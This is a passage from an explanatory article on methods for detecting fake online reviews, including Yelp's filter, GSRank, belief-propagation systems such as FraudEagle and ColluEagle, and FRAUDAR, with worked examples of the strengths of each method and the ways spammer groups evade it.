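| Behaviour | 126 | 164 | 43% | 58% |
| Both | 125 | 141 | 47% | 61% |

Behaviour is still clearly a better signal of fake reviews than wording. But even the combined classifier, which was 86% accurate in the balanced test, would be wrong about more than half of the reviews it flagged.

### Does behaviour predict fraud or the filter?

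All these figures measure agreement with Yelp's filter. If the filter hides reviews by accounts with unusual posting habits, a classifier that uses posting habits will reproduce the filter's decisions whether or not the reviews are fake.

Mukherjee and colleagues addressed part of this problem by leaving out friend counts, usefulness votes and the total number of reviews, because filtering can change all three. For example, a hidden review gets few votes, and its author may abandon the account. This keeps the filter's effects out of the features, but the filter may still use the remaining features to decide which reviews to hide.

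The researchers also argue that Yelp's labels are broadly right. The wording of filtered reviews differs from that of other reviews by more than chance would explain. The people who post them also behave in ways that genuine customers seldom would, and each of the five behavioural signals has a statistically significant link to filtering. Yelp had also been filtering reviews since 2005 and would presumably have dropped a system that didn't work. The researchers admit that none of this is hard evidence.

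The paper finds that people whose reviews were filtered behave oddly, and concludes both that Yelp's filter probably relies on behaviour and that the filtered reviews are probably fake. The first conclusion weakens the argument for the second, because a filter that selects for odd behaviour would pick out people who behave oddly even if every review were honest. The difference in wording has a similar problem, since newcomers may write differently from regulars.

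There is good evidence that Yelp's filter screens for more than fraud. Yelp may not recommend a review because it came from "a less established user", according to its website as quoted in WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2015). Yelp reports that its software uses hundreds of signals of quality, reliability and user activity, and that the software declined to recommend 17% of the roughly 22 million reviews Yelp received in 2025. Yelp's staff removed another 11%.

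Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, examined how Yelp's review filtering affects newcomers by comparing 178,747 reviews that Yelp did not recommend with 707,658 that it did. The median reviewer had written two reviews and had no friends on the site in the first set, compared with 24 reviews and 21 friends in the second. The link between a reviewer's review count and Yelp's verdict held after they controlled for length, spelling, sentiment and an estimate of how likely each review was to be fake. That estimate is a weak control because it came from an n-gram classifier, but the sample did exclude the separate section where Yelp lists reviews that broke its rules, including fakes it has identified.

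The audit is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 study, in which three quarters of the reviewers whose reviews were filtered had posted six or more in a single day. An account with two reviews in total cannot have done that. Either the filter or the spammers changed in the intervening decade, or the two studies counted reviews differently.

Yelp has since reversed many of its labels. In *Reviews in motion*, Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022) returned in 2020 to the businesses in the 2013 study, whose data dated from 2012. Yelp now recommended 41% of the 8,625 filtered reviews they could find again, while only 4% of the recommended reviews were now filtered. The new labels may also be wrong, since some reviews in a second collection switched between filtered and recommended several times in 11 months.

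Amos and colleagues also found that Yelp tends to label an author's reviews alike. They identified 1,175 cases in which Yelp reclassified a review by someone who had written several, and in 924 of them all of that person's reviews ended up with the same label. In one case, Yelp began to recommend a two-star review after its author had posted three more. Labels that depend on the account will favour features that describe the account, such as the behavioural scores.

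Many of the filtered reviews were probably fake, and the study does show that behaviour predicts which reviews Yelp filters much better than wording does. But the 83% measures how accurately behaviour predicts Yelp's labels. Measuring how accurately it detects fraud would take evidence from outside the filter, such as purchase records or confessions like those that exposed the Amazon book reviews. Arjun Mukherjee, the study's first author, says in the University of Houston's *Spotting the Fake Reviews* that "all suspicious patterns may not indicate deception".

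### Scoring accounts without labels

Another way to avoid the filter's labels is to use no labels at all and look for accounts that are statistically unusual. Savage, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation*, do this with star ratings alone. They assume that most reviewers are honest and that honest reviewers broadly agree about a product. Their method works as follows:

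1. Calculate each product's average rating, and call the product good if the average is at least 3 and bad otherwise.
2. Count a rating as a disagreement if it falls on the other side of 3 from the average.
3. Give every account a weight of 1 minus its share of disagreements, recalculate the averages with those weights, and count the disagreements again. Repeat until the weights settle, or at most ten times. This is meant to undo the influence of spammers who have already shifted an average.
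4. Find *p*, the share of all ratings that are disagreements.
5. For an account with *n* ratings and *k* disagreements, calculate the probability of at least *k* disagreements by chance, which is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*. C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* ratings out of *n*.
6. Flag the account if that probability is very small.

Suppose that 10% of all ratings are disagreements and that an account disagrees in four of its ten ratings. The probability of at least four disagreements by chance is about 1.3%. That is below the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, but applying that cut-off to 1.86 million accounts could flag about 93,000 honest ones by chance. Savage and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by the number of accounts, which makes the cut-off about one in 37 million.

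The method flagged 187 suspects in Amazon data. The researchers inspected the top 20 and judged at least 17 to be likely spammers, on evidence such as repeated text and many reviews on the same day. But several of these seem to have been people with a grudge. One had panned album after album by three female pop singers, and another had declared one video game the greatest ever made and given its rivals one star. Savage and colleagues call this "agenda spam". Such reviewers are open about their bias, so the 17 probably include some who were not trying to deceive anyone.

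The method is also much better at finding attacks than at finding paid praise. A hotel with an honest average of 3.4 can buy any number of five-star reviews without producing a disagreement. Of the top 20 suspects, 16 gave one star in more than half of their reviews.

The 2013 Amazon paper combines its nine signals differently, by treating spamming as a hidden variable. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that each account has an unknown tendency to spam, between 0 and 1, and that spam and ordinary reviews produce the nine signals with different frequencies. The program first labels reviews at random. It then revisits each review thousands of times and redraws its label, making "spam" more likely if the account's other reviews currently have that label or if the signals fit the spam group better. Finally, it ranks accounts by their estimated tendency to spam.

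Three employees of online shopping companies judged samples from that ranking. On average, they called 39 of the top 50 accounts spammers, 5 of 50 from the middle, and none of the bottom 50. They had been briefed on warning signs such as suspicious posting trails, so their judgments were not fully independent of the signals.

The researchers also checked the ranking against the wording of reviews, which had played only a small part in producing it. An n-gram classifier could tell reviews by the top 5% of accounts from reviews by the bottom 5% with 77% accuracy. When the researchers split likely spammers into two random groups, a classifier could tell the groups apart with only 57% accuracy. The ranking therefore picks up a real difference between accounts, although it may partly be a difference between prolific and casual writers. Ranking accounts by the sum of the nine signals did almost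 as well, with 75% accuracy.

### Where single-account signals fail

Both unsupervised methods exclude accounts with fewer than three reviews. An account with one review has no second text to compare it with, so self-similarity is undefined. Its first and last reviews are the same, so its burst score is 1, the most suspicious value possible, even if the author is an honest guest. Its share of positive ratings can only be 0 or 1. Single-review accounts were the majority in Jindal and Liu's Amazon data, so these methods often cannot produce a useful score. A site can distrust all new accounts, as Yelp seems to do to some extent, but this hides many honest reviews, and a newly opened hotel may have few reviews from established accounts.

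Spammers can exploit this by dividing their reviews among several accounts, as in the earlier example of 30 fake reviews spread across ten accounts. Suppose again that 10% of ratings are disagreements, and that the fakes are one-star reviews of well-liked hotels. If one account posts them all, the probability of 30 disagreements in 30 ratings is 10⁻³⁰, and the binomial test flags the account. If ten accounts post three each, the probability for each account is one in a thousand, far above the cut-off of one in 37 million. An account with fewer than eight ratings could not reach that cut-off even if it disagreed with the majority every time.

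A group can also make honest customers look like spammers. Suppose the four genuine reviews of the hotel from earlier, which average 2.5 stars, are two two-star and two three-star ratings. Six fake five-star reviews raise the hotel's average to 4.0. Each fake is then 1.1 stars from the average of the other nine ratings, while each two-star review is 2.2 stars away, so by this measure the honest two-star reviewers look twice as suspicious as the fake accounts.

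Here the reweighting in step 3 makes this problem worse, although it is meant to correct it. The fake accounts agree with the new average, so they keep their full weight. If the two unhappy guests have reviewed nothing else, all of their ratings disagree with the average, so their weight drops to zero and the average rises to 4.5. Reweighting helps only if the fake accounts have disagreed with the average often enough elsewhere, and a group large enough to set the average wherever it posts never disagrees with it.

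Savage and colleagues leave coordinated groups to future work, and suggest looking for them among reviewers who have several products in common.

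## Finding groups from shared review histories

Mukherjee and colleagues had already built a detector on this idea in 2012. GSRank (Group Spam Rank) finds sets of accounts that have reviewed several of the same products, scores how suspiciously each set behaves, and revises the scores using the links between sets.

### From products to candidate groups

The search relies on frequent itemset mining, a standard technique for finding things that often occur together. A supermarket can use it to learn which goods its customers buy together, by treating each receipt as a list of goods. GSRank treats each product as a list of the accounts that reviewed it:

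| Product | Accounts that reviewed it |
|---|---|
| Music recorder | A, B, C, D |
| Music recorder Pro | A, B, C, E |
| Screensaver | A, B, C |
| Kettle | D, E |

The support of a set of accounts is the number of products that all of them reviewed. Suppose the minimum support is three. A program can start by counting the products each account reviewed. D and E each reviewed only two, so no set that includes either of them can reach three, and the program can ignore both. It then counts the products shared by the pairs AB, AC and BC, and finally by the trio ABC. All four sets have a support of three, so A, B and C form a candidate group.

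Mukherjee and colleagues ran this search on 109,518 Amazon reviews of manufactured products, written by 53,469 accounts about 39,392 products. They required each group to have at least two accounts and three shared products, and found 7,052 candidate groups. The largest had 11 members, and the most products any group shared was 13.

They chose a minimum of three because they thought sets with only one or two products in common were very likely coincidences. A rough calculation supports the choice. If every account had picked two of the 39,392 products at random, about two pairs of accounts would have picked the same two. With three products each, the chance of even one matching pair would be about 1 in 7,000. *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* (2012) uses the same minimum, on the grounds that two honest people can easily rate the same two products.

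Shoppers don't choose at random, so sharing three products is still weak evidence. The mining step also ignores dates, which *Spatio-Temporal Graph Representation Learning for Fraudster Group Detection* (2022) treats as a general weakness of such methods. Two people who bought the same three gadgets five years apart would become a candidate group. GSRank uses dates only later, when it scores the groups.

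### Eight indicators of group spam

GSRank calculates eight indicators for each candidate group. In the table, *F* and *L* are the dates of the group's first and last reviews of a product, and *A* is the date the product became available for review.

| Indicator | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Time window | 1 − (*L* − *F*)/τ, or 0 if the gap exceeds τ; highest value for any shared product |
| Rating deviation | Gap between the group's average rating and everyone else's, divided by 4; highest value for any shared product |
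| Similarity between members | Average cosine similarity between different members' reviews of a product; highest value for any shared product |
| Similarity within members | Average cosine similarity between one member's reviews of different products, averaged over members |
| Early posting | 1 − (*L* − *A*)/β, or 0 if the gap exceeds β; highest value for any shared product |
| Size ratio | Group members as a share of all the product's reviewers, averaged over shared products |
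| Group size | Number of members, divided by 11 (the largest group) |
| Support | Number of shared products, divided by 13 (the highest support) |

τ is the time beyond which members are unlikely to be working together, and β is the time beyond which a review no longer counts as early. Mukherjee and colleagues started with two months for τ and six months for β, then tuned both to best fit 431 labelled groups. They settled on 2.87 for τ and 8.86 for β, presumably also in months.

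Four of the indicators take a group's highest value across its products, so that a group cannot hide one bad episode among many innocent reviews. However, this means one coincidence is enough to produce a high score. Two honest customers who reviewed the same ten products get the maximum time-window score of 1 if they happened to review one of them on the same day.

Two of the formulas also give odd results for products with few reviews. If nobody outside the group has reviewed a product, the rating deviation treats the outsiders' average as zero. A group that gave five stars then scores 5/4, or 1.25, on a scale meant to stop at 1, while a group that gave one star scores 0.25. The researchers had no launch dates, so they measured early posting from the date of a product's first review. A group that wrote the first review therefore looks early even if the product had been on sale for years.

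### Scoring the three Amazon accounts

The accounts Big John, Cletus and Jake show how the indicators work on a real group. Each of the three products the group reviewed received two of its reviews on 4 December 2004 and one on 8 December, so *L* − *F* is always four days. With τ at 2.87 months, or about 87 days, the group's time-window score is 1 − 4/87, or 0.95.

The early-posting score is probably just as high. If the reviews of 4 December were the first for any of the products, it is 1 − 4/270, or 0.99. Three shared products give a support score of only 3/13, or 0.23, and three members give a size score of only 3/11, or 0.27. The group had a fourth member, whose reviews the researchers left out to save space. None of the nine reviews resembles another, so both similarity scores should be low.

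The calculation leaves out two facts that make these accounts suspicious to a human reader. All nine ratings were five stars, but none of the eight indicators measures agreement within a group, since rating deviation compares the group only with outsiders. The three accounts had also reviewed nothing else, and no indicator records that.

A time-window score of 0.95 is also easier to reach than it sounds. With a τ of 87 days, a group that takes two weeks to post its reviews still scores 0.84, and one that takes a month scores 0.66. But the long window makes the indicator harder to evade. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that groups may now post at different times to avoid detectors that look for bursts. To score zero, a group would have to spread its reviews of every shared product over at least 87 days. That is a drawback if a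 seller has hired the group to launch a new product, because honest reviews will arrive in the meantime.

### Why groups were easier to judge than reviews

To test GSRank, Mukherjee and colleagues needed to know which candidate groups were spammer groups. They employed eight expert judges, four from Rediff Shopping and four from eBay.in, who spent about eight weeks labelling 2,431 of the candidate groups as spam, non-spam or borderline. The judges worked separately. A spam label counted as 1, borderline as 0.5 and non-spam as 0, and the average was the group's "spamicity". For example, a group that five judges labelled spam, two borderline and one non-spam had a spamicity of 0.75.

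38% of the labelled groups were spammer groups at a cut-off of 0.5, and 29% were at a stricter cut-off of 0.7. The judges therefore considered most candidate groups innocent, and three quarters of the innocent groups were pairs of accounts.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Fleiss' kappa, which is (*P* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *E* is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.79. If judges would have agreed half the time by chance, this means they agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers call this close to perfect, but on the scale they cite, values between 0.6 and 0.8 are "substantial" and only higher values are "almost perfect".

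The judges' agreement surprised the researchers, because people are bad at recognising single fake reviews. The researchers' explanation, which the judges confirmed, was that a group lets people compare reviewers. A single five-star review of a music recorder is unremarkable, but the histories of Big John, Cletus and Jake are much harder to explain innocently when seen side by side.

That is probably right, but the judges had far more information than people usually get in such tests. They could see when each member had posted, what else the member had reviewed, what outsiders wrote about the same products, and whether Amazon had verified the purchases. They could also query the researchers' database. The students who did so poorly on Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews had only the text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these records, and a judge might do better on single reviews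 too with the reviewer's full history.

High agreement does not prove that the judges were correct. All eight had received the same list of warning signs, compiled from research papers and consumer websites. The list included praise without caveats and reviews posted close together. Mukherjee and colleagues told the judges to use it at their own discretion, and believed it would improve their judgment without biasing it. But people with the same list will tend to agree even where the list is wrong. Some of the warning signs also resemble GSRank's indicators, which made GSRank more likely to match the judges' verdicts.

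### Linking groups, members and products

A simple way to use the eight indicators is to add them up and rank the groups by the total. This treats each group as a separate case, although groups often share members and products. GSRank assumes that a group is more suspicious if its members also belong to other suspicious groups, or if other suspicious groups have reviewed the same products. It gives each link a weight:

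- The link between a group and a product is the average of five indicators for that product, namely time window, rating deviation, early posting, similarity between members and size ratio.
- The link between an account and a product is the average of the account's rating deviation, the similarity of its repeat reviews of that product, and how early it posted.
- The link between a group and a member is the average of the group's support score, 1 minus its size score, and a measure of how closely the member's posting dates match the others'. The size score counts against the link because each member of a large group contributes less to it.

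The ranking then works as follows:

1. Give every group a score of 0.5.
2. Score each product by multiplying the score of every group that reviewed it by the weight of the link, and adding up the results. Score each account in the same way from the products it reviewed.
3. Recalculate the groups' scores from their members, and then the members' scores from their groups.
4. Recalculate the products' scores from the accounts, and then the groups' scores from the products.
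5. Divide the groups' scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. Go back to step 2, and stop when every group's score changes by less than 0.001.

In the researchers' implementation, this took 96 rounds. Each round multiplies the list of group scores by the same matrix, which combines all the link weights. With repetition, the scores converge on the matrix's dominant eigenvector, a set of scores whose proportions stay the same from round to round.

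An example with only groups and products shows the effect. Groups X and Y have links of 0.8 and 0.4 to one hotel, and group Z has a link of 0.4 to another. All three groups start with a score of 0.5. The first hotel then scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6, and the second scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Multiplying each group's link by its hotel's score gives 0.48 for X, 0.24 for Y and 0.08 for Z, which become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after dividing by their total.

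Y and Z behaved identically, but Y's score is three times as high because X was active at the same hotel. This is useful if X and Y are parts of one campaign. But if Y is a pair of honest guests whose hotel X happened to target, they look more suspicious because of what X did. Z has no link to X, so its score keeps falling towards zero in later rounds. A spammer group that shares no members or products with other groups could therefore rank low, however suspicious its own behaviour is.

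### How well the ranking worked

Mukherjee and colleagues tested GSRank on the 2,000 labelled groups they had not used to set τ and β. RankBoost, which combines several rough rankings into a better one, was the strongest existing method they compared it with. They also tried a support vector machine trained on the judges' labels.

| Method | What it used | AUROC, cut-off 0.5 | AUROC, cut-off 0.7 |
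|---|---|---|---|
| GSRank | Group and individual indicators, with links | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| RankBoost | Group indicators, individual behaviour and wording | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| RankBoost | Group indicators | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Support vector machine | Group indicators | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| RankBoost | Individual behaviour | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| RankBoost | Wording | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Adding individual behaviour and wording to the group indicators barely improved RankBoost's results, so most of GSRank's lead probably comes from the links. The researchers describe GSRank as unsupervised, which is nearly true because it used the judges' labels only to set the two cut-offs.

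The bottom two rows fit the argument that groups hide the evidence against their members. Signals of individual spamming, averaged over the members, worked much worse than signals of what the members did together. The wording of the reviews did no better, perhaps because one group may review many kinds of product, so its reviews share little vocabulary. Helpfulness votes were also a poor guide, because readers often found the fakes helpful.

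In their 2011 forerunner to GSRank, Mukherjee and colleagues ranked 2,273 candidate groups using eight similar indicators but no links. Three judges called an average of 97 of the top 100 groups spam, 11 of the middle 100 and none of the bottom 100. Even this simpler method could sort the clear cases, at least according to judges who had gone through all the indicators beforehand.

### The same indicators on a Chinese site

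The indicators did less well on other data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Uncovering Collusive Spammers in Chinese Review Websites*, applied the same minimums to 1.2 million reviews from Amazon.cn and found 8,915 candidate groups containing 5,055 accounts. Over the following seven months, Amazon deleted reviews by 1,822 of these accounts. Using these deletions and a manual check of the other accounts, they classed 1,937 accounts, or 38%, as group spammers. Because the labels are partly based on Amazon's own moderation, they depend less on researchers' ideas of what spam looks like.

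Three of the eight group indicators still separated spammers from other accounts: time window, early posting and size ratio. The other five did poorly, including support and similarity between members, which had been the two best indicators in the American data.

Xu and colleagues found a plausible reason for each failure. Many advertisements for paid reviewing work banned copying, so the spammers wrote fresh text. Rating deviation failed because groups had written so many of the reviews for unpopular products that they largely set the average rating. Support failed because the spammers had spread their work over many small, overlapping groups. One spammer belonged to 13 candidate groups, and in 12 of them the members had exactly three reviewed products in common, the minimum for a group to be detected. Each group looked like a coincidence on its own, but all 13 had reviewed products of the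 same brand.

Overlap between candidate groups was a clue, since 63% of the spammers belonged to more than one group, compared with 26% of the other accounts. The eight group indicators together also still worked better than linguistic ones, with a support vector machine reaching an F1 score of 0.78 using the group indicators and 0.63 using the linguistic ones. But the results suggest that an indicator can become less useful when spammers change their habits, and that timing and early posting may stay useful longer than copied text because they are part of what the seller is paying for.

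### Fans who look like a group

Honest customers can produce the same patterns. People who like a brand tend to buy its new products soon after launch and review them at about the same time, which raises their scores for time window and early posting. Shopping sites add to the problem by recommending the same products to similar customers.

In *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2016) conclude that it is too strong to assume that accounts that review together also spam together. Liu and Mukherjee, two of the co-authors, are partly criticizing their own earlier work. The data came from Dianping, a Chinese review site, and included two Shanghai restaurants 100 metres apart. The restaurants had 3,196 and 8,686 reviewers, of whom 1,166 had reviewed both. During the busiest two months, only 139 accounts posted fake reviews of both,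 according to Dianping's filter. Many of the other shared reviewers may have lived or worked nearby.

Li and colleagues also grouped accounts across the whole site and measured how often an account had the same label, spammer or genuine, as the majority of its cluster. The figure was 69–72% when they linked accounts through shared restaurants alone, and 83–88% when they counted only reviews of the same restaurant that both accounts posted within three days of each other, during a burst of activity.

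Paid praise is especially hard to distinguish from genuine praise. In *Detecting and Characterizing Extremist Reviewer Groups in Online Product Reviews*, Gupta, Aggarwal and Chakraborty (2020) searched Amazon India for groups of accounts that had reviewed at least 15 of the same brands. Their best classifier distinguished groups with extreme views of a brand from moderate groups with 98% accuracy, but they note that extreme reviewers may not be fake. Proof of purchase didn't show which reviews were genuine, because extreme groups had more verified purchases than moderate ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some sellers refund buyers outside Amazon, so paid reviewers still get the verified-purchase badge. The time window barely differed between the two kinds of group, although it covered all of a brand's products rather than one.

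### Groups that never become candidates

GSRank's test results cover only groups that the mining step had already found. A group that works together on only one or two products falls below the minimum of three, so GSRank does not score it. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest checking such groups with text-based methods, which could catch members who copy one another.

Many accounts fall outside the search for the same reason. According to UCLA Anderson Review, 6.1 million reviewers had written 11 million reviews in Amazon's home and kitchen department, an average of 1.8 each. On Amazon.cn, fewer than 1% of reviewers belonged to any candidate group. A spammer who opens new accounts for every job can avoid the search indefinitely.

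Lowering the minimum would not solve this. With a minimum of one, any set of people who had reviewed the same hotel would be a candidate group, so a hotel with 40 reviewers would produce more than a trillion groups. Calders and Goethals warn more generally in *Mining All Non-Derivable Frequent Itemsets* that a low minimum can make the number of sets prohibitively large.

Large groups also produce a huge number of sets, even at a minimum of three, because every smaller set within a qualifying group also qualifies. Thirty accounts that reviewed the same three products contain over a billion such sets. Both Xu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues kept only the largest version of each group, which shortens the output. But Li and colleagues point out that the underlying search is still NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every large data set. Raising the minimum makes the search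 faster but finds only the most blatant groups.

There can also be more results than people have time to check. Gupta and colleagues found 5,568 candidate groups when they required at least 10 shared brands, 3,746 when they required 15 and 2,817 when they required 20. Even at 15, pairing each group with each of its brands gave about 180,000 cases to label. Three annotators labeled about 1,000 of them in two and a half months.

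A well-organised group can also avoid the search while working on many products, because frequent itemset mining finds only sets in which every member reviewed every shared product. Suppose that seven hotels each want three fake reviews, and that a spammer divides the work among seven accounts like this:

| Account | Hotels reviewed |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | A, F, G |
| 4 | B, D, F |
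| 5 | B, E, G |
| 6 | C, D, G |
| 7 | C, E, F |

Every hotel gets its three reviews, and every account reviews three hotels. But any two accounts have exactly one hotel in common, so a search for groups that share at least three hotels, or even two, finds no candidates. A graph that links any two accounts with a hotel in common would connect all seven, but it would also connect them to any honest guests who reviewed the same hotels.

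## Finding groups in the review graph

Graph methods start from links of that kind and try to separate the seven accounts from the honest guests around them. Some treat an account as more suspicious when its neighbours are suspicious. Others search for unusually dense parts of the graph, or train a neural network to recognise accounts in suspicious positions. Graph methods don't require a group to share three products, so they can consider groups that itemset mining misses.

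### Spreading suspicion between neighbours

Belief propagation gives every node in a graph a starting probability of being fraudulent, then adjusts it based on the node's neighbours. In each round, every node sends each neighbour a message with two numbers, which estimate how likely that neighbour is to be honest or fraudulent given everything on the sender's side of the graph. The program stops when the messages stop changing.

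Akoglu, Chandy and Faloutsos (2013), in *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects*, used this method in a system called FraudEagle. In its graph, the nodes are accounts and products, and the links are positive or negative reviews. The researchers assumed that honest accounts mostly praise good products and criticise bad ones, while fraudsters do the reverse. An account that praises a product everyone else criticises therefore becomes more suspicious. FraudEagle ranks accounts and reviews without needing text or labels.

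Akoglu and colleagues report that FraudEagle uncovered fraudulent bots in a collection of app reviews. ODDS, an online library of data sets, says the collection has 1,132,373 reviews by 966,842 users. At least 83% of those users must have reviewed only one app, so FraudEagle could pass suspicion to them only through that app. Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues (2021), in *Fraud Review Detection*, list the collection among those with no record of which reviews are fake, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from it.

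FraudEagle starts every account with a 50% chance of being fraudulent. Its successor, SpEagle (Rayana and Akoglu, 2015, *Collective Opinion Spam Detection*), adds a node for each review, with a starting suspicion score based on the review's metadata. A later version of the score uses six features, such as how early the review came and whether it was its author's only one. For each feature, the program finds *f*, roughly the share of all reviews that look more suspicious than this one. The score is 1 − √(Σ*f*²/6), so a review in the most suspicious tenth on all six features scores at least 0.9.

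Initial suspicion can also come from accounts a site has already caught. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection*, a 2022 survey, describes a system called TwoFace that looks for accounts close to known manipulators in a graph. Its developers found that manipulators behaved much like other users, so they were easier to detect by their connections than by their behavior.

### ColluEagle and the timing of reviews

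Neither FraudEagle's messages nor SpEagle's take account of whether two accounts posted at about the same time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *ColluEagle*, addressed this by leaving products out of the network and linking accounts directly:

1. Compare every two accounts that reviewed the same product. Their similarity is 4 × Φ(−|Δ*t*|/90) × Φ(−|Δ*s*|/3), where Δ*t* is the gap between the reviews (presumably in days), Δ*s* is the gap in stars, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.
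2. Take the highest similarity across all the products the two accounts share, and link them if it reaches a cut-off, such as 0.6.
3. Give each account a starting probability of being a spammer.
4. Pass messages along the links until they settle, and rank the accounts by the resulting probability.

The formula gives these similarities:

| Gap between reviews | Same stars | One star apart |
|---|---|---|
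| Same day | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 10 days | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 30 days | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 90 days | 0.32 | 0.23 |

At a cut-off of 0.6, ColluEagle links two guests who give the same hotel the same stars within 47 days of each other. One shared hotel is enough, so it can find a group that has worked on only one product. But it also links a great many honest guests to one another, and relies on the messages to tell them apart from the fake reviewers.

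The size of a message depends on the similarity *c* between two neighbours. ColluEagle multiplies a labelling's weight by *eᶜ* if the neighbours have the same label and by *e*⁻*ᶜ* if they have different labels. Suppose account A has a 90% starting probability of being a spammer, account B has 20%, and their similarity is 0.9. A's message to B gives "spammer" a weight of 0.79 and "not a spammer" a weight of 0.21, which raises B's probability from 20% to 48%. A second neighbour just like A, but not linked to A, would raise it to 77%.

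This is useful if B belongs to the campaign, but the arithmetic is the same if B is an honest guest who liked the hotel in the same month. A neighbour with a 10% starting probability sends the opposite message, which cancels A's exactly. A spammer could therefore look more innocent by agreeing with honest guests about a few popular hotels.

In real review graphs, messages can also loop back to where they began, so the program may count the same evidence twice. Researchers accept this approximation because the exact calculation would have to consider every possible labelling of the accounts, which is infeasible for 160,225 accounts.

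The results depend heavily on the starting probabilities. Wang and colleagues tried SpEagle's six features and also a measure taken from the graph alone. For the latter, they multiplied each pair's similarity by the share of products the two accounts had in common, kept links of at least 0.5, and looked for tight clusters. Any two of the seven accounts from the earlier example share one hotel out of the five they reviewed between them, so their link can't exceed 0.2, which is below the cutoff. The measure would therefore give them no starting suspicion for the messages to spread.

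The method strongly links two accounts whose only review is of the same restaurant if they gave the same stars within about two months, because they have reviewed all the same products. This catches spammers who open a new account for every job, but it would also group a restaurant's honest first-time reviewers.

Wang and colleagues tested ColluEagle on two collections of Yelp restaurant reviews from 2004 to 2015, the larger with 608,598 reviews of 5,044 restaurants. They counted an account as a spammer if Yelp had filtered even one of its reviews, so the scores measure agreement with Yelp's filter. That filter removes newcomers' reviews more readily, which may partly explain why a measure that groups first-time reviewers did well.

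Wang and colleagues measured each ranking with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which compares it with a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the top places. For the top 1,000 accounts in the larger collection, ColluEagle scored about 20% higher than SpEagle, and FraudEagle generally did worst. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still useful to know that the systems' lists of the 2,000 most suspicious accounts had little in common. Even ColluEagle's two versions ranked accounts very differently. Wang and colleagues conclude that each catches different spammers and that a site would find more by running several.

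### Searching for dense blocks

A group of accounts that review many of the same products forms a dense block in the review graph, a set of accounts and products with far more links between them than usual. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) searches for the densest block directly. It takes a list of who reviewed what and returns a set of suspicious accounts and the products they seem to have targeted.

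The score of a block *S* is *g*(*S*) = *f*(*S*)/|*S*|, where *f*(*S*) is the total weight of the links inside the block and |*S*| is the number of accounts and products in it. A site can also add points for accounts it already distrusts. Dividing by |*S*| works better than measuring the share of possible links that exist, because a block with one account and the one product it reviewed would already score 100%.

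A link to a product with *d* reviews has a weight of 1/ln(*d* + 5), which is 0.56 for a hotel with one review and 0.14 for a hotel with 1,000. Without this adjustment, the densest block might just be a set of bestsellers and their most active reviewers. Hooi and colleagues chose a logarithm because a weight of 1/*d* would shrink too quickly, making a single link to the hotel with one review count as much as all 1,000 links to the popular one combined.

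Here is a small example with four accounts and three hotels:

| Account | Hotel X | Hotel Y | Hotel Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | no | yes |

Hotels X and Y have three reviews each, so each of their six links weighs 1/ln 8, or 0.481. Hotel Z has two reviews, so its links weigh 1/ln 7, or 0.514. FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the node whose loss costs the least weight, and returns the best block it saw on the way:

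| Step | What remains | Total weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D, X, Y, Z | 3.91 | 0.559 |
| Remove D | A, B, C, X, Y, Z | 3.40 | 0.567 |
| Remove Z | A, B, C, X, Y | 2.89 | **0.577** |
| Remove A | B, C, X, Y | 1.92 | 0.481 |

The score keeps falling after that, so FRAUDAR returns accounts A, B and C with hotels X and Y. It doesn't need to check every possible block, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of reviews.

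Account A's review of hotel Z is camouflage, an ordinary-looking review that a spammer posts to blend in. It doesn't lower the score of the fraudulent block, because it lies outside the block and the weights depend only on how many reviews each product has. If the weights also depended on how active each account was, A could reduce the weight of its fake reviews by posting more ordinary-looking ones.

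If B and C also used hotel Z as camouflage, the block with all three hotels would score 0.71, and FRAUDAR would return that block instead. It would still contain the spammers, but it would also contain Z, which bought no reviews. A site that penalised every product in the block would wrongly penalise Z too.

The largest real test used Twitter follows instead of reviews. In a 2009 graph of 41.7 million users, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between them present. Hooi and colleagues checked a random sample by hand, without knowing which accounts came from the block. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the accounts followed as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts of similar popularity. The block was clearly suspicious, but banning everyone in it would probably have removed many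 accounts with no other sign of fraud.

### From group scores to learned embeddings

Dhawan, Gangireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Spotting Collective Behaviour of Online Frauds in Customer Reviews*, combined graph search with embeddings of accounts, in which accounts with similar connections get similar lists of numbers. Their system, DeFrauder, works as follows:

1. Make a node for every product at every star rating, such as "hotel X, five stars". Link two nodes if the same accounts gave both ratings within 20 days.
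2. Merge overlapping sets of accounts into candidate groups, and keep those that average more than 0.4 on six indicators of group spam.
3. Score each pair of accounts on how closely their reviews of the same product match in timing, stars and wording, and on how much their product lists overlap.
4. Convert the resulting network of accounts into embeddings.
5. Rank the groups by how close together their members' embeddings are.

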